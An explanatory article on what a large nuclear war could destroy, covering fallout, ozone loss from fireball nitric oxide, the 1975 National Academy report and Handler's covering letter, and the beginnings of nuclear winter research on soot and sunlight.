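# Nuclear winter, ozone loss and the question of what nuclear war could destroy: civilisation, the human species or the biosphere

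## What nuclear war might destroy, and how the atmosphere comes into it

Since the 1970s scientists have studied whether a large nuclear war would ruin only the countries that fought it, or whether changes to the atmosphere would also harm the rest of humanity and other life on Earth. Philip Handler, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, described the main question of a study that the Academy released in October 1975 as "Would the biosphere and the species, Homo Sapiens survive?" His answer was yes. The Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied on arms control, quoted his covering letter with some alarm in *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World* (1975), an issue of its newsletter.

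Most of the argument about what nuclear war could destroy concerns two atmospheric effects. One is the loss of ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the Sun. The other is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities cools, darkens and dries the Earth's surface.

### Five outcomes

Handler combined two questions that could have different answers, and left out what most people would fear first. Five outcomes need separate names.

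- Destruction of the warring states: the countries that exchange nuclear weapons lose their governments, cities and industry and a large part of their people, while other countries carry on.
- Collapse of civilisation: states, industry and large-scale food supply break down across the world and stay broken for a long time, though people survive.
- Human extinction: every human being dies, either at once or because the survivors dwindle over later generations.
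- Mass extinction: a large share of the world's species disappears in a geologically short time, as happened 66 million years ago, when the last dinosaurs other than birds died out.
- Destruction of the biosphere: all living things on Earth die, and the systems that sustain them fail.

The list looks like a staircase on which each step includes the ones below it. Two hard cases show why that picture misleads.

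Suppose every industrial state has failed and the world's population has fallen from eight billion to three million, who farm by hand in a few southern valleys. More than 99.9% of humanity is dead, and civilisation has collapsed about as completely as it can. Yet the species survives, and three million is roughly the usual estimate of the world's population when farming began. Whether the species lasts also depends on things other than the death toll, such as whether the groups can keep seed through a bad year and live close enough to intermarry. Smaller versions of this have happened. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, pointed to high civilisations in the archaeological record that ceased to function after some great shock while their people lived on. The lead story in the Federation's newsletter, a piece of fiction,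 has a worse outcome. It ends with the population of countries far from the war in "irreversible decline", which would mean gradual extinction.

If the last human groups died out one after another over a century, from failed harvests and disease, almost every other species would remain and the biosphere would be in no danger. The American writer Jonathan Schell had a similar image in mind, of life going on in a country emptied of people, when he titled the opening chapter of *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) "A Republic of Insects and Grass". Conceivably, farmers could also survive an event that killed most wild species. The extinction of 66 million years ago shows that the biosphere can survive a mass extinction.

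Even if Handler was right, his "yes" ruled out only human extinction and the destruction of the biosphere, not the complete collapse of civilisation. Careful writers have been more confident that nuclear war could destroy civilisation than that it could destroy the human species. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in 1983 that an all-out war would destroy contemporary civilisation, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people and, "with a certain degree of probability", destroy the human species. The astronomer Carl Sagan placed this passage at the head of an essay on nuclear war and climate (1983). The Academy warned in its *National Academy Of Sciences Resolution* (1982) that a general nuclear war could destroy "civilization as we know it". The following year the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues, in *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War*, treated the loss of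 civilisation's biological supports, the disruption of the biosphere, the extinction of many species and the extinction of humanity as separate possibilities. They wrote only that one could not exclude human extinction.

### The bombs, then and now

Physicists express the energy of a nuclear explosion as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 released about 15 kilotons. Warheads on modern missiles and aircraft commonly release hundreds of kilotons. The largest test, a Soviet one in 1961, released 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

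The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues 2025), a regularly updated count from the Federation of American Scientists, puts the stock at about 12,187 at the start of 2026. Russia holds about 5,420 of these and the United States about 5,042. China has 620, France 370 and Britain 225, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have about 510 between them.

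The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The number in military stockpiles, available for use, rose by about 130 during 2025 to 9,745, and missile crews keep between 2,100 and 2,200 of these on high alert. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

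Scientists in the 1980s modelled much larger wars than most that planners now consider. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, published the broadest assessment of that decade. SCOPE's *Physical and Atmospheric Effects* put the arsenals of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact at about 12,000 megatons in total, and treated as plausible a war in which more than 12,000 warheads delivered 6,000 megatons. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The Academies' committee also thought a state was more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it.

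The danger does not fall in proportion to the megatons used. SCOPE's scientists stressed that the effect of smoke depends most on how many warheads explode over cities and industrial centres. Several small warheads on several cities could start many more city fires than a megaton exploded over a missile silo in open country.

### Why the damage near a target stays there

Most of what people picture when they think of nuclear war happens close to the explosions. SCOPE estimates that blast and heat cause death and devastation over an area of up to 500 square kilometres per megaton, about the size of a major city. Even if a 6,000-megaton war devastated that much land per megaton with no overlap between explosions, which is impossible, the total would be 3 million square kilometres, or 2% of the Earth's land. A large part of the population of the countries under attack would live in that area,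 but the blast itself would not reach countries far from the targets, such as Argentina.

Local fallout reaches further. A bomb that explodes at ground level draws up about 100,000 tonnes of soil and debris per megaton, and the larger grains, which carry about half of the bomb's radioactivity, mostly come down within a day. In 1954 the United States' Castle Bravo test in the Pacific released 15 megatons instead of the expected 8. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat 90 miles downwind and the inhabitants of Rongelap Atoll 100 miles downwind, and contaminated about 7,000 square miles of ocean, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975). For its own 6,000-megaton war, SCOPE calculated that people who took no shelter would receive lethal doses over about 7% of the land of the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. That area is uncertain,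 because weather and modelling choices can change the area for a single explosion by a factor of two to four, and in one sample case a detailed treatment of overlapping plumes tripled it. Even with these corrections, the lethal zones would stay on the same continents.

Distant countries could still suffer badly from the loss of trade with the combatants, but only the air can carry physical damage to all of them.

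### Two layers of air

How far the air carries material depends on how high the material rises. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where weather happens, and its top is about 7 or 8 kilometres up at the poles and 16 to 18 kilometres up at the equator. Air in this layer generally gets colder with height, so warm air from the ground keeps rising, water condenses and rain falls. The rain removes particles from the air, and a particle that takes up water lasts about a week there, according to the National Academies committee.

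The stratosphere lies above the troposphere and extends up to about 50 kilometres. Its temperature rises with height, and warm air resting on colder air does not tend to overturn, so the layer mixes very little vertically and almost no rain forms in it. Particles leave mainly by sinking under their own weight, and after volcanic eruptions they have typically stayed up for one to several years. A slow circulation carries stratospheric air from the tropics towards the poles and down again over about three years. Dark particles that enter the stratosphere over one continent therefore have time to spread over the others and shade them through several growing seasons.

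Ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise injure living things at the surface. By absorbing sunlight it also warms the upper stratosphere, which makes the stratosphere stable.

The yield of a nuclear explosion determines how much of its cloud reaches the stratosphere. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the cloud from an explosion of a few kilotons stays in the lower atmosphere, part of it enters the stratosphere above about 30 kilotons, and nearly all of it does at 2 to 5 megatons. Any smoke from burning cities that reaches the stratosphere is lifted there by the heat of the fires and then by the sunlight its soot absorbs.

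### Fallout as a global threat

In the 1950s, the worldwide danger people feared was radiation. By 1955, bomb tests had raised public alarm about contamination of air, water and food, and the United Nations responded by setting up a scientific committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR. The committee's first report provided the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty against testing in the atmosphere, according to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016). The best-known fictional version of the fear is Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which war has killed everyone in the Northern Hemisphere and the people of Melbourne wait for the fallout to drift south and kill them too.

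The main problem with the story is timing. Nuclear weapons get some or all of their energy from fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms, and the fragments are radioactive. Each kind of fragment has a half-life *h*, the time in which half of it decays, so after a time *t* the fraction left is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The intense radiation that kills within days comes from fragments with short half-lives. But particles can spread round the whole world only if they are fine enough to stay in the air for a long time, and the short-lived fragments decay during that time.

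In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), UNSCEAR compared the amount of strontium-90 that nuclear tests had sent into the global atmosphere with the amount that later reached the ground, and found that the debris had stayed aloft for 1.1 to 1.3 years on average. In 1.1 years, iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, halves about fifty times, leaving essentially nothing, while strontium-90, with a half-life of nearly 29 years, loses less than 3%. Debris in the troposphere comes down sooner, while more of it is still active, but it lands mainly at the latitudes where the bombs went off. The fallout that reaches the far south is mostly strontium-90 and caesium-137, which give their dose over decades.

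The tests also give a rough idea of the radiation dose. Between 1945 and 1980 governments exploded 543 devices in the atmosphere with a total yield of 440 megatons, of which 189 came from fission. These explosions gave the average person a dose equal to about 2.3 years of natural radiation, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1993). A 6,000-megaton war with half its yield from fission would release about sixteen times as much fission energy. If the dose rose in proportion, it would equal a little under forty years of natural radiation, received over a long period.

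SCOPE's scientists calculated the dose from fallout, accounting for how wind and rain would spread the debris. They found an average lifetime dose of 10 to 20 rads in the Northern Hemisphere, 20 to 60 rads in its middle latitudes, and as much as 100 rads in "hotspots" of several hundred thousand square kilometres. The Southern Hemisphere's dose was about one-twentieth of the Northern Hemisphere's, or between half a rad and one rad. By comparison, a dose of 600 rads over a short time is lethal.

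Small doses of radiation spread over billions of people still kill many of them. For a 10,000-megaton war and a world of 5 billion people, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated between 1.5 and 30 million cases of cancer and genetic damage over thirty years. The Office of Technology Assessment expected long-term radiation deaths in the millions, compared with tens or hundreds of millions from the immediate effects. This would be among the worst health disasters in history, but it would not endanger the species. The agency listed the idea that accumulated fallout would end all life on Earth among the "far-fetched" speculations of earlier years.

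SCOPE's figures leave out the radiation that people would take in with food and breath, and SCOPE noted that strikes on nuclear power plants and reactor waste could raise long-term doses to several times its estimates. The 2025 National Academies committee did not fill these gaps because fallout was outside its remit. But even if SCOPE's estimate were ten times too low, the average dose in the Southern Hemisphere would be only 5 to 10 rads over a lifetime. Killing everyone in Melbourne, as in Shute's novel, would take a dose hundreds of times larger than SCOPE's, delivered over a short time.

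### From war to extinction, step by step

That leaves smoke and ozone loss, which both do harm through a chain of causes. Some number of warheads explode over cities, and the heat and blast start fires whose size depends on how much there is to burn. The fires produce soot, the dark part of smoke. Rain removes some of it, and the rest reaches the upper troposphere and the stratosphere. There it blocks sunlight, so the surface cools and rainfall drops. Chemical reactions in the disturbed stratosphere destroy ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. Harvests fail, ecosystems suffer, and people die, most of them from hunger. The surviving population then either recovers or dies out.

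Each step in the chain is uncertain, and the National Academies committee emphasised that the total uncertainty grows with each one. The committee found human behaviour especially hard to predict at the start, when commanders choose targets, and at the end, when markets, governments and trade networks react to the shock.

The five outcomes depend on different parts of this chain. The explosions alone are enough to destroy the warring states. Civilisation elsewhere could collapse because food runs out, or partly because trade stops, which could happen even without smoke in the atmosphere. Human extinction would require nearly every step to go badly, including the last, in which the survivors fail to recover. Mass extinction and the destruction of the biosphere depend on how cold, darkness and ultraviolet light affect wild species, and have little to do with whether people rebuild.

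Nuclear fireballs also destroy ozone, whether or not any city burns. They heat the air so strongly that nitrogen and oxygen combine into gases that break ozone down. Scientists worked out this process about a decade before they studied the smoke from burning cities.

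## Ozone loss from fireballs and the 1975 finding that humanity would survive

Sunlight constantly makes ozone in the stratosphere, and chemical reactions break it down. Short-wave ultraviolet light splits an oxygen molecule (O₂) into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone (O₃). About 4,500 tons of ozone form this way every second, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and natural reactions remove roughly as much. If something speeds up the removal, the amount of ozone falls until the two processes balance again.

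Nitric oxide (NO) is the main gas that destroys ozone, and in the undisturbed stratosphere it comes mainly from bacteria. In *Newly Recognized Vital Nitrogen Cycle*, the Berkeley chemist Harold Johnston (1972) described how microbes in soil and seawater give off nitrous oxide, a small part of which turns into nitric oxide in the stratosphere. He estimated that nitric oxide normally accounts for 50 to 70% of all ozone destruction.

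### How a fireball makes nitric oxide

Air consists almost entirely of nitrogen and oxygen, which hardly react with each other at ordinary temperatures. Above about 2,000 kelvin (some 1,700°C) they combine quickly into nitric oxide, which breaks up again just as quickly, so the air settles at a proportion of nitric oxide that rises with temperature. If the air cooled slowly, nearly all the nitric oxide would turn back into nitrogen and oxygen. Air around a nuclear explosion cools within milliseconds to seconds, and the reactions become too slow to keep up. The proportion therefore stays at its value for somewhere between 1,700 and 2,500 kelvin, which is 0.3 to 2% of the air by volume.

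The National Academies' *Chemistry*, a chapter of a 1985 report on the atmosphere after a nuclear war, estimates how much nitric oxide a nuclear explosion produces. The shock wave heats and cools a shell of air, making about 0.8 × 10³² molecules per megaton. The centre of the fireball keeps about a sixth of the bomb's energy and cools over several seconds as it rises and mixes with colder air. The total could be as low as 0.4 × 10³² molecules if the centre absorbs the shell and heats it again, or as high as 1.5 × 10³² if it breaks through the shell and mixes with fresh air. The committee settled on 10³² molecules per megaton, which weigh about 5,000 tons.

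That figure rests on theory alone. Sedlacek and colleagues analysed stratospheric samples after a 4-megaton Chinese test in 1976 and inferred about ten times as much nitric oxide as the theory predicts. The 1985 committee could not explain the discrepancy.

### How nitric oxide destroys ozone

Once in the stratosphere, nitric oxide takes part in two reactions:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

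A molecule of nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes nitrogen dioxide. The nitrogen dioxide then gives its extra oxygen atom to a free one, becoming nitric oxide again, and can repeat the cycle. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom, which could have formed another ozone molecule, into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The cycle is called catalytic because nitric oxide acts as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up.

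A small amount of a catalyst can therefore destroy a great deal of ozone. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986), the SCOPE volume on the atmosphere, puts the stratosphere's natural stock of nitrogen oxides (NO and NO₂ together) at 0.5 to 1.5 × 10¹¹ moles, against 7 × 10¹³ moles of ozone. Nitrogen oxides control the amount of ozone even though ozone molecules outnumber them by several hundred to one. By the same estimate, 400 to 900 megatons of nuclear explosions would double the natural stock of nitrogen oxides.

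A ton of nitric oxide destroys far more ozone at 30 kilometres than at 15. The cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which ultraviolet light splits from ozone, and these are much more common higher up. Lower down, nitrogen dioxide is more likely to absorb sunlight and split into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom. That atom forms a new ozone molecule, so there is no net loss of ozone.

### Aircraft first, then bombs

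Concern about nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere began with passenger aircraft. In the late 1960s the industry expected to build 500 or more large supersonic airliners, which would cruise in the stratosphere and release their exhaust there. Scientists first worried about hydrogen compounds in the exhaust. After calculations suggested this danger was small, Johnston in California and Paul Crutzen in Sweden independently pointed to the nitrogen oxides, which form when a jet engine heats air.

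In 1971 Johnston calculated how much ozone aircraft exhaust would destroy, and the result depended heavily on how far the exhaust spread vertically. He assumed that the aircraft cruised at 20 kilometres and that their exhaust stayed up for two years. The ozone loss was 3% if the exhaust stayed within a layer one kilometre thick and 23% if the same amount spread between 17 and 25 kilometres.

The physicists Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman then noticed that the large bomb tests of the 1950s and early 1960s must have put great quantities of nitrogen oxides into the stratosphere, so ozone records from those years might show whether the cycle worked as Johnston thought. Goldsmith and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the tests of 1952 to 1958 had added as much nitrogen oxide as more than a hundred Concordes in full operation, with no evident harm to the ozone layer, and that the aircraft were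 therefore safe. Martin (1979), in *The Bias of Science*, objected that an equal mass of gas may have a different effect if it enters at a different height, place and time. Martin was equally critical of Johnston for making assumptions about where the exhaust spread and how long it lasted that favoured a large estimate of ozone loss.

### What the bomb tests could prove

The nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 were the best case to examine. In those two years the United States and the Soviet Union exploded very large bombs totalling about 300 megatons, which by the usual estimate produced 1.5 million tons of nitric oxide.

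Chang and Duewer (1973), in *On the Possible Effect of NOx Injection in the Stratosphere*, entered the dates and yields of the tests into a computer model that represented the Northern Hemisphere as a single column of air. They found that the annual average ozone column would have dropped by at most 4%. They thought this figure was too high because most of the Soviet tests took place in the polar night, when no sunlight drove the cycle, and because their formula overestimated the height of the largest clouds. They also explained why nobody could have detected the ozone loss from a single bomb. Inside a fresh cloud, the nitric oxide would destroy almost all the ozone within seconds, but a week later the cloud would still cover only about 0.1% of the globe and would drift past any measuring station in a day or two.

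Johnston, Whitten and Birks (1973), in *Effect of nuclear explosions on stratospheric nitric oxide and ozone*, used strontium-90 from the tests to estimate where the bombs' nitric oxide had gone. Balloons and aircraft had mapped the strontium-90 in the stratosphere, and bombs produce the two substances in a ratio known to within a factor of six. Most of the nitric oxide was low in the stratosphere and far to the north, where it could destroy only a few per cent of the ozone. Worldwide records showed that ozone rose by about 5% between 1963 and 1970, which might have been the ozone layer returning to normal.

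The rise in ozone might also have had another cause. The fall before it was about 2.2% and had begun before most of the large bombs went off. Other researchers attributed the changes to weather. Bauer and Gilmore (1975) also examined satellite measurements taken after a French test in 1970. In *Effect of Atmospheric Nuclear Explosions on Total Ozone*, they concluded that the data gave no statistically significant evidence that nitrogen oxides destroyed ozone in a cycle.

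So the tests agreed with the theory but did not confirm it. They probably rule out an effect much stronger than the models predicted, since a loss of 15 or 20% would have been hard to miss. But estimating the ozone loss from a war meant extrapolating from tests whose effect was at the edge of what instruments could detect to a war with more than thirty times their yield.

### The 10,000-megaton war

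In July 1974, John Hampson, an atmospheric scientist who had worked on missile defence for the Canadian government, publicly suggested in a *Nature* article, "Photochemical war on the atmosphere", that a full exchange between the superpowers could destroy nearly the whole ozone layer and expose the Earth to intense ultraviolet light for a year or more. Whitten, Borucki and Turco (1975) set out to quantify his suggestion in *Possible ozone depletions following nuclear explosions*.

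The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency requested the 1975 National Academy of Sciences study in April 1974, three months before Hampson's article appeared, according to the foreword that the agency's director, Fred Iklé, wrote for its booklet. This conflicts with the claim in Martin (1988), *John Hampson's warnings of disaster*, that the article led directly to the study. Hampson may still have influenced what the Academy's scientists chose to look at, and they covered ozone in more detail than any other subject.

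The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, published *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations* in 1975. The report covers the effects of a 10,000-megaton war on countries far from the explosions. The committee assumed 5,000 explosions of 1 megaton and 500 of 10 megatons. Each megaton would produce 5,000 tons of nitric oxide, for a total of 50 million tons, enough to increase the stratosphere's natural stock of nitrogen oxides 15- to 20-fold.

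The committee estimated that the Northern Hemisphere would lose 30 to 70% of its ozone. William Stockton, who covered the report's release for the Associated Press in October 1975, wrote in *Mankind would survive nuclear war* that some of the nitrogen oxides would cross the equator and the Southern Hemisphere would lose 20 to 40%. The southern ozone layer would largely recover in about four years.

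Ultraviolet light at the ground increases faster than ozone declines. Pittock and colleagues later calculated that a 10% ozone loss at 30° north would raise biologically harmful ultraviolet light by about 25%, and that a loss of 40 to 50% would multiply it by five. The Academy's committee expected incapacitating sunburn soon after the war and, in the northern middle latitudes, 3 to 30% more skin cancer for forty years. It thought crops might also be damaged. Ultraviolet light also slows photosynthesis, stunts plants and kills bacteria and insects. Most organisms have some protection, such as fur, pigment or the ability to repair their cells, and plankton swim deeper by day. The committee knew little about how many species a sudden large increase would overwhelm, but it judged natural ecosystems resilient enough to recover almost completely within about 25 years.

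The committee said that less ozone and more dust might change the climate, but that present knowledge was "insufficient to predict these effects", and it did not rule out serious changes. If half the bombs exploded at ground level, they would throw up some 25 billion cubic metres of rock and soil, about twice as much as the volcano Krakatoa did in 1883. Krakatoa had cooled the world only slightly, so the committee thought the war's dust would probably do no more, though it noted a large uncertainty.

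The 1975 report did not consider smoke. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to the 1985 report, acknowledges that no assessment before 1982 had included the atmospheric effects of smoke from fires. Researchers had studied only the burns and destruction that the fires of a nuclear war would cause locally.

### Handler's letter

On the morning of 2 October 1975, reporters began telephoning the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether the Academy had gone mad. The Academy was about to publish the report with a press release that began, "Mankind would 'probably' survive a nuclear war." Philip Handler's covering letter left out the "probably".

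The Federation called the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had paid for the study, and warned that the study was about to have the opposite of its intended effect. The Federation argued that no study could be sure of survival, and that it was hard to see what use a government could make of the news that mankind "might" survive. Its staff were more alarmed when they got hold of a copy. The FAS Public Interest Report, the Federation's newsletter, called Handler's letter "bizarre". It said he had trumpeted a conclusion that the study did not really reach, and had then explained that nobody should rely on it because the committee had left out political, economic and social effects. He had also warned unnamed distant countries not to start a third world war in the hope of ruling what was left.

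At the press conference the agency's officials distanced themselves from Handler, stressing that the study revealed the "magnitude of our ignorance" and arguing that damage to the environment would itself deter an attack. Iklé likewise wrote in his foreword that the uncertainties were so great that they ought to discourage anyone from using nuclear weapons, and that a massive attack might seriously harm the attacker even if the victim never fired back. The Federation was unconvinced by this argument too. It replied that, for a superpower that was itself a target, harm from its own weapons would be trivial compared with the harm from the other side's retaliation.

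Handler told the press that the letter was personal. But the Academy had bound it into the report, and the Federation pointed out that it was the only part a lay reader could follow. Handler had introduced stricter review of the science in the Academy's reports, but apparently nobody reviewed his covering letters.

The Federation's main objection, which it gave to the press, was that the conclusion "proves little", because one researcher might at any time come up with a mechanism that proved the Academy "flatly wrong". In the short story on the front of its newsletter, ten or twenty unexpected mechanisms turn out to be disastrous, and the survivors learn that the Academy's study had been "a bit optimistic".

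### What the report supported

Handler wrote in his letter that much of the planet would appear to have recovered "if all relevant factors have indeed been adequately considered". He then told readers that mankind would survive, as though this condition had been met. But the committee had said that it could not predict the effect on climate, and knew little about how wild species would respond to ultraviolet light.

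In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment summarised the report in much gloomier terms, saying that a large nuclear war might do irreversible damage to the environment. Small changes could greatly reduce food production, and many of the people who knew how to adapt farming to them might be dead. Scientists did not understand the processes well enough to say how such damage would happen, so they could not estimate how likely or severe it would be. The Office thought these conclusions still held, apart from the discussion of ozone.

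Handler and the Office were describing the same document, and both had grounds for what they wrote. The committee had examined ozone loss, fallout and dust, and had found that in distant countries most of the effects it could calculate would fade within a few decades. Genetic damage would last longer. The committee expected radiation to cause about 2% more genetic disease in the next generation, and this increase would take four more generations to fall by half. Still, the results were evidence that ozone loss, fallout or dust would not kill everyone. Handler went further and predicted that humanity would survive, which the report could not support because it covered only the known mechanisms.

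The Federation was right on this point, but anyone can say of any study that an unknown mechanism may turn up. That possibility is a reason not to be certain of survival, but it is not a reason to think extinction likely. New research can also make a known danger look smaller, as happened with ozone loss within a few years.

### Why warhead size mattered more than total yield

A bomb's nitric oxide goes where its cloud goes, and a bigger bomb sends its cloud higher. Chang and Duewer used a formula from Foley and Ruderman for the top and bottom of the cloud:

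top = 21.64 × *Y*^0.2 km, bottom = 13.41 × *Y*^0.2 km

Here *Y* is the yield in megatons. The cloud from a 10-megaton explosion lies between about 21 and 34 kilometres up, inside and above the thickest part of the ozone layer. The cloud from a 1-megaton explosion lies between about 13 and 22 kilometres, and that from a 300-kiloton explosion between roughly 10.5 and 17.

By the 1980s chemists had also changed their minds about the bottom of the stratosphere, concluding that below about 17 kilometres extra nitrogen oxides produce a little ozone. The ozone forms mainly as methane breaks down, in a process like the one in city smog. The nitrogen oxides from a small warhead would therefore do hardly any harm to the ozone layer unless they drifted upwards.

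The superpowers had meanwhile been replacing large warheads with smaller ones. They were fitting missiles with several warheads, each aimed at its own target (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs), and these had to be lighter than the single warheads they replaced. In its 1979 assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment cited both developments as reasons to doubt that a war would seriously deplete the ozone layer. It thought depletion likely only if nitrogen oxides entered at 24 kilometres or higher, which would take a thousand or more explosions of well over a megaton each, or possibly explosions at high altitude. It did not rule out ozone loss, and said the theory would probably change again.

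It did change, and some of the danger returned. The 1985 National Academies committee collected calculations for different kinds of war. Most of the figures below are hemispheric averages at the time of greatest ozone loss.

| War modelled | Total yield (megatons) | Ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 1975 committee's mix of 1- and 10-megaton bombs | 10,000 | 65% (at 45° north) |
| All US and Soviet strategic warheads | 10,600 | 51% |
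| Only the strategic warheads above 0.8 megatons | 5,670 | 42% |
| Only the strategic warheads of 0.8 megatons or less | 4,930 | 16% |
| The 1985 committee's main case, with no warhead above 1.5 megatons | 6,500 | 17% |
| The same case plus 100 warheads of 20 megatons | 8,500 | 43% |
| A 1982 scenario from the journal *Ambio*, mostly small warheads | 5,740 | about 0 |

The two halves of the strategic arsenal have nearly the same yield, but the half with the large warheads destroys more than twice as much ozone. Adding 100 very large bombs to the 1985 committee's main case raises the loss from 17% to 43%. The ozone layer then takes about four years from its low point to recover half the loss, compared with about two years in the main case.

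The first row comes from a calculation with the newer chemistry, and its result lies inside the 30 to 70% range of 1975. Pittock and colleagues observed more generally that, for large amounts of nitrogen oxides high in the stratosphere, a decade of revisions to the chemistry had hardly changed the estimated ozone loss. For small warheads the revisions mattered a good deal. The 1975 committee's estimate was about right for the war it assumed, but by the 1980s the superpowers no longer had the weapons to fight that war. Warheads of the size now common on missiles would leave most of their nitrogen oxides close to the height at which these gases stop destroying ozone. Schell (1982) listed the 1975 report among the main sources for *The Fate of the Earth*, so the book relied on a scenario that was already out of date when it appeared.

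Many large explosions over one missile field could open a temporary hole in the ozone layer above it. Frederick Luther, a researcher at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated a local loss of up to 70% that lasted several days. But the 1985 committee thought that winds blowing at different speeds at different heights would fill such a hole within hours.

Hampson worried about bombs exploded far above the ground, especially the nuclear-tipped interceptors that defended Moscow against missiles. He feared that a small attack on the city might set off enough of them to damage ozone over an area the size of a continent. Crutzen had the impression that the nitrogen oxides from such explosions would probably stay too high to destroy much ozone, but he did not work it out in detail. Hampson wrote to more than fifty political leaders and persuaded none of them to commission the research.

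In 1982 Crutzen and the chemist John Birks recalculated the ozone loss for a war fought with the newer, smaller warheads and found that it would be slight. They then studied the smoke from the fires.

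## How smoke could cool the Earth, and the dispute of the 1980s

In 1981 the editor of *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, asked Paul Crutzen to contribute to a special issue on nuclear war. Crutzen recalled in a memoir, reprinted in *Paul J. Crutzen* (Crutzen and Brauch, 2016), that he had expected to update the old ozone estimates. John Birks, who had worked with Johnston on the bomb tests, was on sabbatical in Crutzen's division in Mainz and joined him. They started with ozone and then turned to smoke. Crutzen knew the subject well because he had spent several years measuring the gases given off by burning forests and grassland in Colorado and Brazil.

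In their 1982 article, "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon", Crutzen and Birks assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn, about the area of Denmark, Norway and Sweden together. That would release 200 to 400 million tons of particles over two months. Rain and settling would remove each particle within five to ten days, so only part of the total would be in the air at any time. If the smoke spread over half of the Northern Hemisphere, there would be 0.1 to 0.5 grams of it above each square metre. They calculated that this would cut the noon sunlight reaching the ground in summer by a factor of 2 to 150.

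Smoke from forest fires had already blocked sunlight on a smaller scale. In October 1918, smoke from fires in Minnesota hid the Sun completely over Cincinnati at 3:35 in the afternoon. In September 1950, smoke from more than 100 fires in western Canada halved the sunlight in Washington, DC, on cloudless days and left the city 4 to 6°C cooler than it would otherwise have been.

Crutzen and Birks suspected that burning cities would matter enormously but lacked the data to estimate how much smoke they would produce. Crutzen later recalled concluding that the smoke would strongly cool the continents, but the 1982 article predicted only "important changes" in land temperatures and winds. It did not address how far temperatures would fall, as Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) note in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a history of the debate from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.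 Some studies of weapons effects in the mid-1960s had mentioned that smoke might affect the climate, according to a 1985 article in Physics Today, but Crutzen and Birks were the first to estimate the loss of sunlight.

### Why soot cools the ground and heats the air

Normally, most sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which then warms the air from below. The ground also constantly loses heat as infrared radiation. Soot absorbs visible sunlight about ten times as strongly as it absorbs infrared, so a high layer of soot absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground but lets much of the ground's heat escape. The soot layer warms and the ground below it cools. Greenhouse gases have the opposite effect because they let sunlight in and hold infrared back.

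How much particles cool the Earth depends heavily on their colour. Dust and the oily droplets from smouldering fires mostly scatter sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground. *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990), a review of early research, estimates that about 10 million tons of pure soot, which absorbs sunlight, would disturb the Earth's heat balance as much as 100 million tons of particles that only scatter it.

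The heated layer, like the stratosphere, resists overturning. It suppresses the rising currents that make rain clouds, so less smoke washes out in rain. Sunlight also makes the sooty air lighter than the air around it, so it rises and carries the soot with it, a process called self-lofting. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (December 2025), Cheung, Kushner and colleagues simulated putting 20 million tons of soot into the air over the United States and Russia. In their simulations, the air some 18 kilometres up warmed by as much as 45°C, averaged over the globe.

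The sea stores so much heat that its surface would cool by only a few degrees, which would limit the cooling on coasts. The interiors of continents would cool fastest. Smoke from forest fires has cooled land in the same way on a small scale. In September 1987, smoke from fires in Oregon and California lay in the Klamath River valley for three weeks, and daytime temperatures fell as much as 20°C below normal, though night temperatures hardly changed.

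### How much light gets through

Each equal amount of soot in a beam's path removes the same proportion of the light that is left. Written as a formula:

I = I₀ · exp(−τ)

Here I₀ is the sunlight arriving at the top of the soot layer, I is the sunlight leaving the bottom, and τ (tau) is the optical depth, a measure of how strongly the layer blocks light. At an optical depth of 1, about 37% of a vertical beam gets through, and at 2 about 14%. The optical depth is the mass of soot above each square metre multiplied by the absorption per gram:

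τ = *m* × *k*

Turco and colleagues take *k* to be 7 square metres per gram, so a gram of soot absorbs as much light as a perfectly black sheet of 7 square metres. Measured values range from about 4 to 10.

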